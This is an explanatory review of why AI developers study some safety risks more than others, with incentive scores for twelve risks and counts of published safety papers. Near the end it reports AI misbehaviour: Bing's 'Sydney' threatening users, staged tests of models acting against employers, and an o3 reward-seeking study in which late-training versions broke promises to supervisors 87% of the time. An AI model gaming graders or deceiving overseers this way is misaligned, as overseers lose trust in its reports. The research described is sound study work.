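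TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, scored 81%. Three tests of social bias scored between −37% and 33%. A test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer, scored −67%, which means more capable models were more sycophantic. By this measure, ordinary commercial progress would reduce false answers but not sycophancy.

One weakness of the method as a guide to incentives is that a developer may see no need for separate research on a problem that shrinks whenever models improve. The result also depends heavily on the choice of test. One part of the bias test scored −37% and another scored 77%. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a test of whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour by AI agents. The link with general knowledge was strong (0.71, where 1 is perfect) when safe and unsafe cases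 had equal weight, but weak (0.16) when only the safe ones counted. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that some safety properties improve as models grow, some worsen and many do neither.

Release announcements offer more direct evidence, because companies use them to tell customers how a safeguard may inconvenience them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for cyber misuse and slow or stop it. Anthropic advertised new models that would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. Safeguards against weapons can therefore annoy paying customers, but research that makes the safeguards more precise helps sell the product.

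Product fit scores +2 if the research would make the product better or cheaper for most customers, and +1 if it would do so for only some. It scores 0 if the research would make little difference or if its gains and losses would roughly cancel out. It scores −1 if the likely fix would make the product somewhat less useful or engaging, and −2 if it would remove the main reason people pay for the product.

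### Regulatory salience

Regulators encourage study when they name a risk, demand evidence about it and can punish a company that has none. Allmendinger and colleagues note that fines for practices that the European Union's AI Act prohibits can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual sales could owe $3.5 billion.

A developer may also study a risk because it expects regulation. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies have reason to develop safety tests to shape the ones regulators later adopt. But they also see a risk for companies, because research can make new rules more likely. Better methods for explaining a model's decisions could lead governments to require explanations, and a clear demonstration of deception could lead them to restrict the models. Companies may therefore have the least incentive to investigate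 risks that regulators have only begun to consider.

Regulation can lead companies to study a risk without publishing what they find. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but need not disclose them to the public, so a company could investigate an incident thoroughly without outsiders learning anything from it.

Regulation is the simplest incentive to score because the text of laws and official orders is easy to check. A risk scores +2 if an adopted law or order requires developers to test for it or guard against it, +1 if officials name it but require less, 0 if they mostly ignore it, and −1 if researching it is likely to prompt rules that developers would rather avoid.

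### Reputational asymmetry

Customers, officials and potential recruits may admire a developer for investigating a danger, but they may also blame it for what it finds. Delaney and colleagues note that a company can use safety tests to claim that its models are safe, and that a failed test can harm its reputation. They also warn that publicity about deliberately misaligned models could alarm people without conveying that the research is meant to prevent harm. A rival that has never investigated the danger has no findings to report, so it may seem safer.

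Companies may have more incentive to study dangerous abilities, because a test showing that a model could help someone attack a computer network also shows that the model is good with computers. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning also implies that the technology is powerful. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same document and thought the company was playing down the danger to sound as normal as possible. If he is right, there is a limit to how much alarm a company finds useful.

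Reputation is the hardest incentive to score without guessing, so the score comes from four yes-or-no judgements:

- add 1 if investigating the risk earns visible credit with customers, officials or recruits;
- add 1 if an alarming result would also show that the model is capable;
- subtract 1 if an alarming result would contradict what the company tells customers or the public;
- subtract 1 if outsiders would be unlikely to discover the problem by themselves.

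The last point matters because a company loses less by admitting something that others were about to reveal.

### Adding the incentives together

A developer has a financial reason to study a risk when the following sum is positive:

*Private value of study = product gain + penalties avoided + damages avoided − expected cost of an unfavourable finding − research cost*

An unfavourable finding shows that a product is more dangerous than outsiders believed. Its expected cost is the chance of such a finding multiplied by the legal and reputational losses it would cause. The penalties and damages count as avoided only if the developer acts on what it learns.

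The figures below are an illustration. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are invented.

| | Hallucination | Emotional dependence, before lawsuits | Emotional dependence, after lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product gain | 50 | −10 | −10 |
| Penalties avoided | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damages avoided | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| Expected cost of an unfavourable finding | −5 | −15 | −20 |
| Research cost | −10 | −5 | −5 |
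| **Private value** | **+40** | **−28** | **+5** |

A company recovers the cost of studying hallucination through its product, even if nobody sues, but studying emotional dependence doesn't pay until lawsuits arrive. Lawsuits make a bad finding more expensive, because victims can use it in court, but they increase the value of preventing harm by much more. In this example, the study of emotional dependence becomes worthwhile once the damages avoided exceed 35.

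The example also shows why legal protection for research may not be enough alone. Before the lawsuits, a law that removed the whole cost of an unfavourable finding would raise the study's private value from −28 to −13, so the developer still wouldn't do it. After the lawsuits, the same protection would raise the value from +5 to +25.

The developer decides separately whether to publish. By then it has already paid for the study, so it only has to weigh the credit for publishing against the harm from revealing its findings to attackers, rivals, journalists and lawyers.

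Research cost also affects what companies study and can explain a good deal of it, though it isn't one of the four incentives. Chalkidis and Søgaard list five causes of the present allocation of effort, and say that the list rests heavily on their own perception. Two of them, regulatory compliance and corporate incentives, overlap with the framework. They also suggest that researchers prefer harms that are easy to identify, such as violent images, and topics on which they expect quick progress. Their fifth cause is that academics follow the industry's lead because companies have the money, computing power and staff. If ease of measurement is a better predictor of what developers study than the four incentives are, the framework adds little.

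### Scores for twelve risks

Nobody outside a developer knows the real amounts in the sum, so the table uses the coarse scores defined above. The legal cost of an unfavourable finding counts under liability, and damage to the company's image counts under reputation. The scores are this reference's own and describe the incentives of a typical leading developer in mid-2024. An arrow shows a change by late 2026, which later evidence can test.

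A total of 3 or more predicts heavy study, with most leading developers working on the risk continually. A total of 1 or 2 predicts some study, by several developers from time to time. A total of 0 or less predicts little study, because the incentives would not justify the cost of the research. The prediction for publication starts at the same level. It drops one level if the reputation score is negative, and another if detailed results would give attackers, rivals or opposing lawyers information they lack.

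| Risk | Liability | Product fit | Regulation | Reputation | Total | Study | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +1 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +3 | Heavy | Some |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 | +4 | Heavy | Some |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 0 | −1 | +2 | +2 | +3 | Heavy | Some |
| Cyberattack | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +4 | Heavy | Some |
| Misaligned behaviour | −1 | 0 → +1 | +1 → +2 | −1 | −1 → +1 | Little → some | Little |
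| Emotional dependence | −1 → +2 | −1 | 0 → +1 | −2 → −1 | −4 → +1 | Little → some | Little |
| Demographic bias | +1 | 0 | +2 → +1 | 0 → −1 | +3 → +1 | Heavy → some | Heavy → little |
| Environmental cost | 0 | +2 | +1 | −2 | +1 | Some | Little |
| Job loss | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 | Some | Some |
| Copyright in training data | +2 | −1 | +2 | −2 | +1 | Some | Little |
| Harms from many companies' agents interacting | 0 | 0 → +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 → +1 | Little → some | Little → some |
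| Abuse of AI by the developer itself | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | Little | Little |

**Hallucination.** A person harmed by a false answer has the transcript as evidence, but lawsuits were still rare (+1). Accuracy helps nearly every customer (+2). China's 2023 draft rules would have required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", but the final version dropped this requirement, as Delaney and colleagues note (0). A developer earns credit for candour but has to admit that its product is unreliable (0). Methods that reduce false answers would also help rivals, so companies would probably limit what they publish about them.

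**Jailbreaks and prompt injection.** A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the model reads, such as an email. A business whose agent obeys a hidden instruction would have records and a contract to sue on (+1). Businesses want agents that strangers can't hijack, though stricter safeguards also block some harmless requests (+1). The AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models (+2). Security work earns credit, which roughly offsets the embarrassment of a weakness that outsiders could have found anyway (0).

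**Biological and chemical weapons.** The damage could far exceed a developer's wealth, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that many developers probably see falling behind competitors as the greater threat to their survival (0). Safeguards block some legitimate questions about biology (−1). A US executive order then in force required developers of the most advanced systems to share safety-test results with the government (+2). Testing looks responsible, and an alarming result also shows that the model knows a lot of science (+2).

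**Cyberattack.** The victim of a hack seldom knows which model the attacker used, if any (0). The skills that worry developers also help customers find bugs, but safeguards interrupt legitimate security work (0). The same executive order applied (+2), and an alarming result again shows that the model is capable (+2). Details of findings about weapons or hacking could help an attacker, so the prediction is that companies will publish less than they study.

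**Misaligned behaviour.** A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving the people who oversee it. Records showing that a developer knew of the tendency could support a negligence claim (−1). In 2024, research on power-seeking risked limiting the goal-directed behaviour that makes agents valuable, which offset the benefit of more obedient models. By 2026, customers were leaving agents to work alone for long periods, so they had more reason to want obedience (0, then +1). Officials named loss of control as a concern in 2024, and California and the EU adopted rules covering it in 2025 (+1, then +2). Experts give developers credit for the work, but a deceptive assistant is at odds with how developers market their products, and outsiders can't see most of what happens in training (−1).

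**Emotional dependence.** At first, a victim would have needed the developer's data to show what caused the harm, but later suits relied on chat records that families already had (−1, then +2). A less absorbing chatbot may get less use (−1). Lawmakers ignored the problem in mid-2024 but had begun to name it by 2026 (0, then +1). A bad finding would contradict the chatbot's image as a helpful companion and reveal something outsiders couldn't easily measure, though after the lawsuits developers could get some credit for investigating (−2, then −1).

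**Demographic bias.** Discrimination law lets identifiable people sue, although they may sue the employer or lender that used the model instead of its developer (+1). The benefit to most customers is small, and Ren and colleagues' results give no clear reason to score it higher or lower (0). European and American discrimination rules applied in 2024. The US federal government later turned against much of the work on bias, but other rules remained (+2, then +1). The same political change reduced the credit for doing this work (0, then −1). Outsiders can run most bias tests, so in 2024 a developer gained little by hiding its results.

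**Environmental cost.** Hardly anyone can trace an injury to one company's electricity use (0). But electricity is a large expense, so a developer that measures and reduces its consumption can charge customers less (+2). The AI Act calls for an estimate of a model's energy consumption (+1). Publishing high figures would contradict companies' climate promises and reveal information that outsiders can't calculate themselves (−2). The framework therefore predicts that developers measure energy use privately and say little about it.

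**Job loss.** Workers generally can't sue the maker of a tool that replaces them (0). Studying which tasks customers automate doubles as market research (+1). Officials worry about job loss but demand little from developers (+1). Developers get credit for the research, and a model that can do someone's job is clearly capable. But a finding of job loss would contradict the claim that AI helps workers, and would depend on data that only the developer has (0). Summary figures would give rivals little they could use.

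**Copyright in training data.** Rights holders are already suing, and courts can order a developer to produce its training records whether or not it has analysed them (+2). Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement that the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* calls unprecedented. Removing protected works could make a model worse (−1). The AI Act requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data (+2). A damaging finding would contradict claims of lawful training and reveal hidden facts (−2). Opposing lawyers would read anything a developer published, so developers will probably keep most of this research private.

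**Harms from many companies' agents interacting.** Delaney and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whom to blame when several companies' systems cause a failure together (0). Few such agents were in use in 2024, but customers now need agents that can work with others. Much of the benefit still goes to other companies, a problem Tsoy also finds in AI supply chains (0, then +1). Unclear responsibility makes rules hard to write (0), and a developer can expect little credit or blame (0).

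**Abuse of AI by the developer itself.** A company's leaders could secretly train a model to favour their own political or commercial interests. The proof would probably be in the company's own files, so an internal study could create evidence against the company (−1). Preventing such abuse would change little for an ordinary customer (0). In 2024, most rules concerned what models do and how customers use them (0). A bad finding would cause a scandal over abuse that outsiders might otherwise never discover (−2).

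### What would refute the framework

The simplest test is to rank the twelve risks by total score and by how much developers study them, then compare the two rankings. With only twelve risks, the correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and a correlation close to zero would mean the framework fails.

Besides correlating well, the scores should predict better than simpler explanations, such as how severe experts think a risk is or how easily researchers can measure it. Even a trivial rule can look accurate. Wang and colleagues found that answering "unsafe" to every question on one safety test earned a better headline score than five of 21 models. Predicting little publication for all twelve risks would match half of the 2024 predictions in the table, so the framework has to do clearly better than that rule.

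Individual cases can also count against the framework. If several developers study a risk heavily for years even though its total score is 0 or less, the scores omit something important. If only one developer does so, its values or history may be the reason. The framework would also be wrong about publication if developers were as willing to publish findings that embarrass them as findings that flatter them.

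The arrows allow a sharper test, because many features of a risk stay the same while an incentive changes. Research on emotional dependence should increase after the lawsuits, and publication on bias should fall after the political change. If research on emotional dependence increased before anyone sued, or never increased, liability can't be the explanation. An increase after the lawsuits would still be ambiguous, since the tragedy behind a lawsuit may also prompt a company's staff to study the risk.

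The greatest danger is choosing scores that match what developers are already known to study. The table contains 48 scores for mid-2024, and changing a few of them by one point would alter several predictions. Small samples make this worse. Wang and colleagues at first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

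To reduce the danger, the table gives all four incentives equal weight, because choosing the weights afterwards would make almost any result fit. The evidence used to set a score should also be separate from the evidence used to test it. For example, Reuel and colleagues interviewed developers' staff about why their companies run some evaluations and skip others. Those interviews can help test the framework, but using them to set the scores as well would be circular.

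Ideally, two people who didn't know the research record would score the risks independently, using written rules, and then report how often they agreed. Allmendinger and colleagues came close. They wrote their coding rules before applying them, had two language models label a sample of incidents separately, and checked some of the labels against a human's. Researchers can also preregister a study by publicly recording its predictions and methods before collecting the data. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses in advance, but no independent record shows when, so they call their results exploratory.

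The same label applies to the scores in the table. They date from December 2026, when much of the evidence was already public, and no second scorer has checked them. Their agreement with research published before then is therefore weaker support than a successful prediction would be. A stronger test would compare the same scores, unchanged, with what developers study and publish in 2027 and 2028.

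## Counts of published safety research

Counting developers' research papers is a natural first test of the four incentives. The two most detailed counts are now partly out of date, since Delaney and colleagues covered three companies up to July 2024, and Strauss and colleagues compared five companies with six American universities up to March 2025. Newer counts extend into 2026, but they describe the whole field better than they describe individual developers.

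### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues looked for technical research on building AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or help people do large-scale harm. They read the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and searched a large preprint server for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the three. They found 80 relevant papers from January 2022 onwards and assigned each to the approach that fitted it best.

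| Approach | What researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even on tasks that people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's internal workings | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep behaviour steady on strange or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | 11% |
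| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce a model's attempts to gain power | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make models report what they believe | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find new kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build misbehaving models in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harmful interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
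| Controlling untrusted AI | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 0 | 0% |

Human feedback has the most papers, with 31, as expected if companies favour research that helps their products, since this work also made chatbots much more helpful. But the category includes speculative ideas such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person picks the winner. Debate wasn't ready for use in products, and the published totals don't show how many of the 31 papers were about ideas like it.

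Robustness is a more direct test. Customers won't give an important job to a system that behaves unpredictably in unusual situations. Microsoft learned this when its newly launched Bing chatbot threatened users as an alter ego called "Sydney". Making a system more robust can lower its best performance by making it more cautious, but Delaney and colleagues thought the trade-off would often be commercially worthwhile. Robustness ranks third by number of papers, which fits that view, especially as companies have good reason to keep some of this work from attackers.

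Product fit explains the count for honesty less well. Delaney and colleagues judged that honest AI would be extremely valuable to companies, because fewer false answers could open new markets, but they found only three papers on it. Some of the research was still too theoretical to attract a company, and a company might keep a useful method secret. The dataset covered large-scale dangers, so it may also have left out ordinary papers on reducing factual errors. The low count is therefore only weak evidence against product fit.

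Interpretability research is harder to explain with the framework. Understanding how a model works may eventually help a company improve it, but only indirectly. Delaney and colleagues attribute 12 of the interpretability papers to Anthropic, and suggest that the company's values and history may explain them better than incentives that all companies share.

The framework also predicted that developers would publish little on misaligned behaviour in 2024. Papers specifically about power-seeking, honesty, model organisms and control make up 7 of the 80, which supports the prediction. But research on human feedback and interpretability is also partly meant to stop models from pursuing the wrong aims, and including it raises the total to 57, which contradicts the prediction. The framework scores risks, while Delaney and colleagues counted methods, and one method can address several risks. Product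 fit can explain why companies published so much on human feedback, but it doesn't reconcile the interpretability research with the prediction.

The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety matches the framework but partly reflects the search rules. Google DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation among AI agents. Delaney and colleagues knew of this work but excluded it for reasons such as the title lacking the right keywords or the first author working elsewhere. Errors in their code had also left relevant papers out of an earlier version of the count, and they corrected these errors in September 2024.

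### Hallucination compared with misinformation

Strauss and colleagues focused more on the harms of products already in use. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. They found most of the papers in OpenAlex, an open research database, and the rest on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They then used a keyword search, followed by a check with a language model, to identify 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.

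Computer science papers often have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, added half a paper to OpenAI's total. By this count, the universities produced 3,578 generative AI papers and the companies 1,527, so the universities produced about 2.3 times as many.

They then searched the titles and abstracts of all these papers, including those not about safety, for words associated with particular risks and settings. The last two columns below show each figure divided by the group's total output.

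| Topic | Academic papers | Corporate papers | Academic, per 1,000 | Corporate, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (hallucination, factual and coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Behavioural (sycophancy, persuasion, addiction, reward hacking) | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Commercial (advertising, hiring) | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
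| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation (including spam and phishing) | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |

Companies published 24 papers on accuracy, compared with 28 from academia. At the overall ratio of corporate to academic papers, companies would have published about 12. They published 8 papers on misinformation, where the same ratio would have produced about 23.

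Accuracy and misinformation research both concern false text, but a hallucination mostly hurts the customer who asked the question. Spam, phishing and disinformation mostly hurt other people, and sometimes the customer produces them. If product fit guides corporate research, companies should publish more on accuracy than on misinformation, and Strauss and colleagues found that they do.

Liability could have contributed to the difference, because a false answer is easier to trace to a developer than a phishing email is. The comparison also rests on small numbers, since companies published only about a dozen more papers on accuracy than expected.

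Ease of measurement doesn't explain the interest in accuracy so well. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that false information is harder to identify than violent or sexual content, because the facts must be checked and may be disputed. But when they searched papers from leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025, they found that false information was one of the two largest safety topics, along with discrimination and hate speech. Violent, sexual and illegal content came fourth of five. Their search covered researchers of every kind and combined factual errors with deliberate disinformation, so it is weak evidence about companies in particular. It does show that many researchers will work on a problem even when it is hard to measure.

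Companies published 6 behavioural papers, close to the 7 or so expected from the overall ratio. None of the papers from either group dealt with addiction or relationships with chatbots, a subject that later became important in court. Some of the corporate work was still unflattering to the companies. Anthropic researchers found that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, sometimes favour a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. This is a fault in the training method that made chatbots popular, and a company concerned only with its image would have had reason not to publish it.

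### Whether companies neglect these risks more than universities do

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the behavioural and business risks of products in use. Their main evidence is that the topics in the table account for only 4% of corporate papers. But the same topics account for only 6% of academic papers, so the charge against companies as a group is fairly weak when they are compared with universities. Companies also devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability overall, 16% compared with 12% for universities.

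The difference between companies and universities is larger than the combined figure suggests, though, because accuracy makes up about a third of the corporate papers in the table and only about an eighth of the academic ones. Without the accuracy papers, the shares fall to roughly 3% for companies and 5% for universities. Companies published about as much as the ratio would suggest on sycophancy and auditing, and far less on misinformation and medicine.

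The medical figures should be read with caution because only 26% of those papers were about safety. The share for finance was 18%. A paper on using a language model to summarise hospital records could count towards "medicine" without discussing any danger. New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington have medical schools, so their researchers have a reason to write about hospitals whatever they think of the risks. The misinformation figures are better evidence of a gap, though only 38% of those papers were about safety.

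The framework fits bias less well. It predicted that developers would publish heavily on demographic bias in mid-2024. Strauss and colleagues report that corporate attention to bias had waned by the end of their data, when only academics still gave much attention to ethics and bias. Their data end two months after the US administration changed in January 2025, so the new government's hostility to this work can't explain much of the decline. Either the regulatory pressure was weaker than its score indicated, or companies met it without writing papers.

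Companies' research on the social side of AI was already narrow before ChatGPT. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, studied papers from 2010 to 2022 on the ethical, social and legal dimensions of AI. They began with 1,771 firms that held at least one US AI patent. Of the 519 that had published any AI research, 34.5% had published something on responsible AI.

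Ahmed and colleagues also compared the 100 firms and the 100 universities that had written the most conventional AI papers. The firms did about as much conventional research as the universities but published less on responsible AI, and the gap remained when the researchers gave more weight to highly cited papers. The firms' work covered fewer topics and addressed moral questions, ethical consequences and the environment less often. The framework would predict the shortage of environmental papers.

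These averages describe leading developers less well than they describe the hundreds of firms that never trained a large general-purpose model. IBM, Google and Microsoft published on responsible AI at rates comparable to those of elite universities. Half of the 50 most-cited papers at the leading responsible-AI conferences had an author from industry, and Google contributed to ten of them.

Ahmed and colleagues also examined more than 32 million citations from patents to scientific papers and found that industry patents rarely cited work on responsible AI. This suggests that much of the field's research does not fit well into products, although a company can use an idea without patenting anything. They also mention related patent evidence that firms may publish such research mainly to satisfy regulators or improve their reputations.

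### Concern about existential risk as a rival explanation

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on a focus on existential risk as well as on money. Existential risk means the danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. In their account, research on alignment and on dangerous abilities grew out of a philosophy that gives great weight to unlikely catastrophes. People who hold this view worry that a model may one day act on its own, so they study the model before release and pay less attention to how a business sells it or a hospital uses it. Strauss and colleagues think this outlook spread through the companies and eventually into universities, partly through research centres at Berkeley and Stanford.

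Neither this explanation nor product fit gives a company much reason to study misinformation, so the eight corporate papers on it don't help distinguish the two explanations. Research on hallucination is more useful for that. A company worried mainly about extinction would have no special reason to study wrong answers to everyday questions, but companies wrote about accuracy at twice the academic rate.

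Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers, all of them on large-scale risks. Only 4 were about power-seeking, model organisms or control, the topics that deal most directly with an AI system turning against the people who made it, while 31 were about human feedback. One might expect more research on those three topics if fear of extinction had set the agenda.

That number might be low for other reasons. Control was a new idea, and Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper, from outside the three companies, that used the term in this sense. They also found few real examples of AI systems seeking power at the time, so researchers had little to observe. Interpretability supports the existential-risk explanation because its commercial benefit is uncertain, while someone who fears that a future model will deceive its makers has a strong reason to want to see inside it.

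Concern about catastrophe could help explain why companies devote more of their papers to safety than universities do, and commercial usefulness could help explain which kinds of safety research they do most. One way to test the influence of ideas would be to check whether Berkeley and Stanford resemble the companies more than the other four universities do, but the risk table combines all six.

### Newer counts, to 2026

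The field has grown so quickly that most safety papers are more recent than either dataset. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis, covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. A language model read each title and abstract and classified 2,328 papers as AI safety. Safety papers made up 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026 (excluding NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place).

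Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, or 28% of the total. Another 584 papers covered adversarial robustness or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and 457 covered alignment training. Only 45 covered multi-agent safety, 9 covered control and 5 covered model organisms.

Delaney and colleagues found roughly this pattern inside companies, but most of these papers had little company involvement. Google DeepMind authors appeared on 107, OpenAI authors on 74 and Anthropic authors on 51, so the three companies together contributed to at most about a tenth. If researchers with no product to protect also publish little on control and model organisms, corporate incentives can't fully explain the shortage.

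Chalkidis and Søgaard would reply that academics follow the companies' lead. This reply works for some topics but not very well for model organisms, a method that Anthropic researchers pioneered. A better objection is that the 2026 analysis counts conference papers but leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where safety researchers often publish.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, three of them devoted to AI ethics and society. The share of papers on safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking the share on ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated measurements, and only 11% mentioned harms that directly affect society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, none as the main subject.

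Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. Silva used a language model to sort the papers and told it to treat discrimination, loss of privacy and unfair burdens as ethics, and misalignment, misuse and catastrophe as safety. Each paper could have only one label, so a paper mainly about racial bias would usually count as ethics, however dangerous its author considered the problem. The conferences that accepted research on race may be more telling. The three ethics conferences accepted 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of those focused on race, so this research seldom appears at the technical conferences that publish most safety research.

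Silva argues that developers' safety frameworks help cause this separation by influencing which tests researchers build and which projects get funding. The figures don't distinguish companies from universities, so they can't show whether Silva is right.

### What a count of papers can miss

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) shows the difficulties most clearly. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index. A language model estimated from the titles alone whether each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Safety's share appeared to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023.

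One reader soon pointed out that the count had missed the many safety posts Anthropic publishes on a separate alignment blog. Another noted that Google DeepMind does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its chatbot, which lowers safety's share of its papers. This reader added that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so nobody can calculate safety's share of the relevant research from public documents.

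Suppose two companies each write 20 safety papers and 80 papers on making language models more capable. Each publishes all its safety papers but only 5 of the others, to keep its methods from rivals. If the first company publishes nothing else, 80% of its published papers are about safety. If the second also has a science division that publishes 100 papers on subjects such as biology, its figure is 16%, even though the two companies did the same research on language models.

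Finke acknowledged much of this and called the connection between the measurement and the real question dubious. The margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. An item on a publications index also differs from a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seemed to post less readily than Anthropic. Counting preprints and weighting them by number of authors would measure effort better, but it would still miss work the companies don't publish.

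Ahmed and colleagues found that keyword searches tend to exaggerate the amount of responsible-AI research. A search for "fairness", for example, turned up a paper on sharing capacity fairly in WiFi networks. Keyword searches can also miss relevant work. The medical keywords that Strauss and colleagues list are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so their search could miss a paper about patients and diagnosis. The definition of safety affects the counts at least as much. Chalkidis and Søgaard used keywords and a broad definition that included hate speech and fairness. They put safety at about 12% of conference papers in 2025, twice the share in the two counts that relied on a language model.

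Papers also differ greatly in importance. In the data Strauss and colleagues gathered, OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations each and Carnegie Mellon's averaged 19. Universities wrote almost six times as many papers on medicine as the companies did, but the companies' papers had more citations in total. However, citations are an unreliable way to adjust paper counts for importance, because a single paper can change the result. The citation totals omitted one of OpenAI's best-known papers on human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations, while all the OpenAI papers they included had 17,709 combined.

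Finally, these counts leave out some documents in which companies report safety research. Developers regularly test their models for help with biological weapons and report the results in system cards, which Strauss and colleagues deliberately left out of their data. Only 3 of the 2,328 conference papers in the 2026 analysis were mainly about biological risk, so anyone who read nothing else would think the risk was neglected.

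## Forecasts from 2024 compared with later research

After their count of 80 papers, Delaney and colleagues forecast in September 2024 that companies would probably stay weakly motivated to do three kinds of safety research they were doing little of: model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Two years later, the forecast looks mostly wrong about model organisms and right about safety by design. The forecast about multi-agent safety has held up only where the agents belong to different companies.

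### Model organisms of misalignment

Delaney and colleagues thought companies had little to gain from building misbehaving models, called model organisms, to study them. Customers and journalists care more about visible measures such as content filters. Model organisms are also usually simpler than the best models, so a company learns little from the research about improving its products.

The results might also lead to new regulation or help victims prove negligence. The one exception Delaney and colleagues allowed for was Anthropic, which had pioneered the method and might continue even against its incentives.

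Companies have since published a good deal of this kind of work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 47 different outputs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Judging by their titles, at least 11 concern deception, sabotage, reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend) or similar misbehaviour. Of these 11, four are from Anthropic, three are from OpenAI, three are from Google DeepMind, and one is an exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. At least four more studies with authors from these companies appeared in 2026.

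In the 2024 dataset, 7 of the 80 papers (9%) were specifically about misaligned behaviour, compared with at least 23% of Arb Research's list. The comparison is rough because Arb Research included blog posts and left out research on misuse, which raises its percentage. Its list is also incomplete, since the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

Most of these papers don't describe model organisms in the strict sense. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, for example, tested whether ordinary models would act against their employer in staged situations. So the forecast's wording has held up better than its reasoning. A company worried about negligence claims should be even more reluctant to catch its ordinary models misbehaving, because it can't say it built them to misbehave.

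### Two studies of reward-seeking

OpenAI took part in one study that a company afraid of creating evidence would probably have refused. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in a training run. The run used reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at many tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. It included no safety training.

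A model trained this way might learn to do what its developer intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader will reward and produce that, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which it has learned.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task but OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

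| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed its developer's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern, breaking its promise more often when it believed the leaders wanted the task finished.

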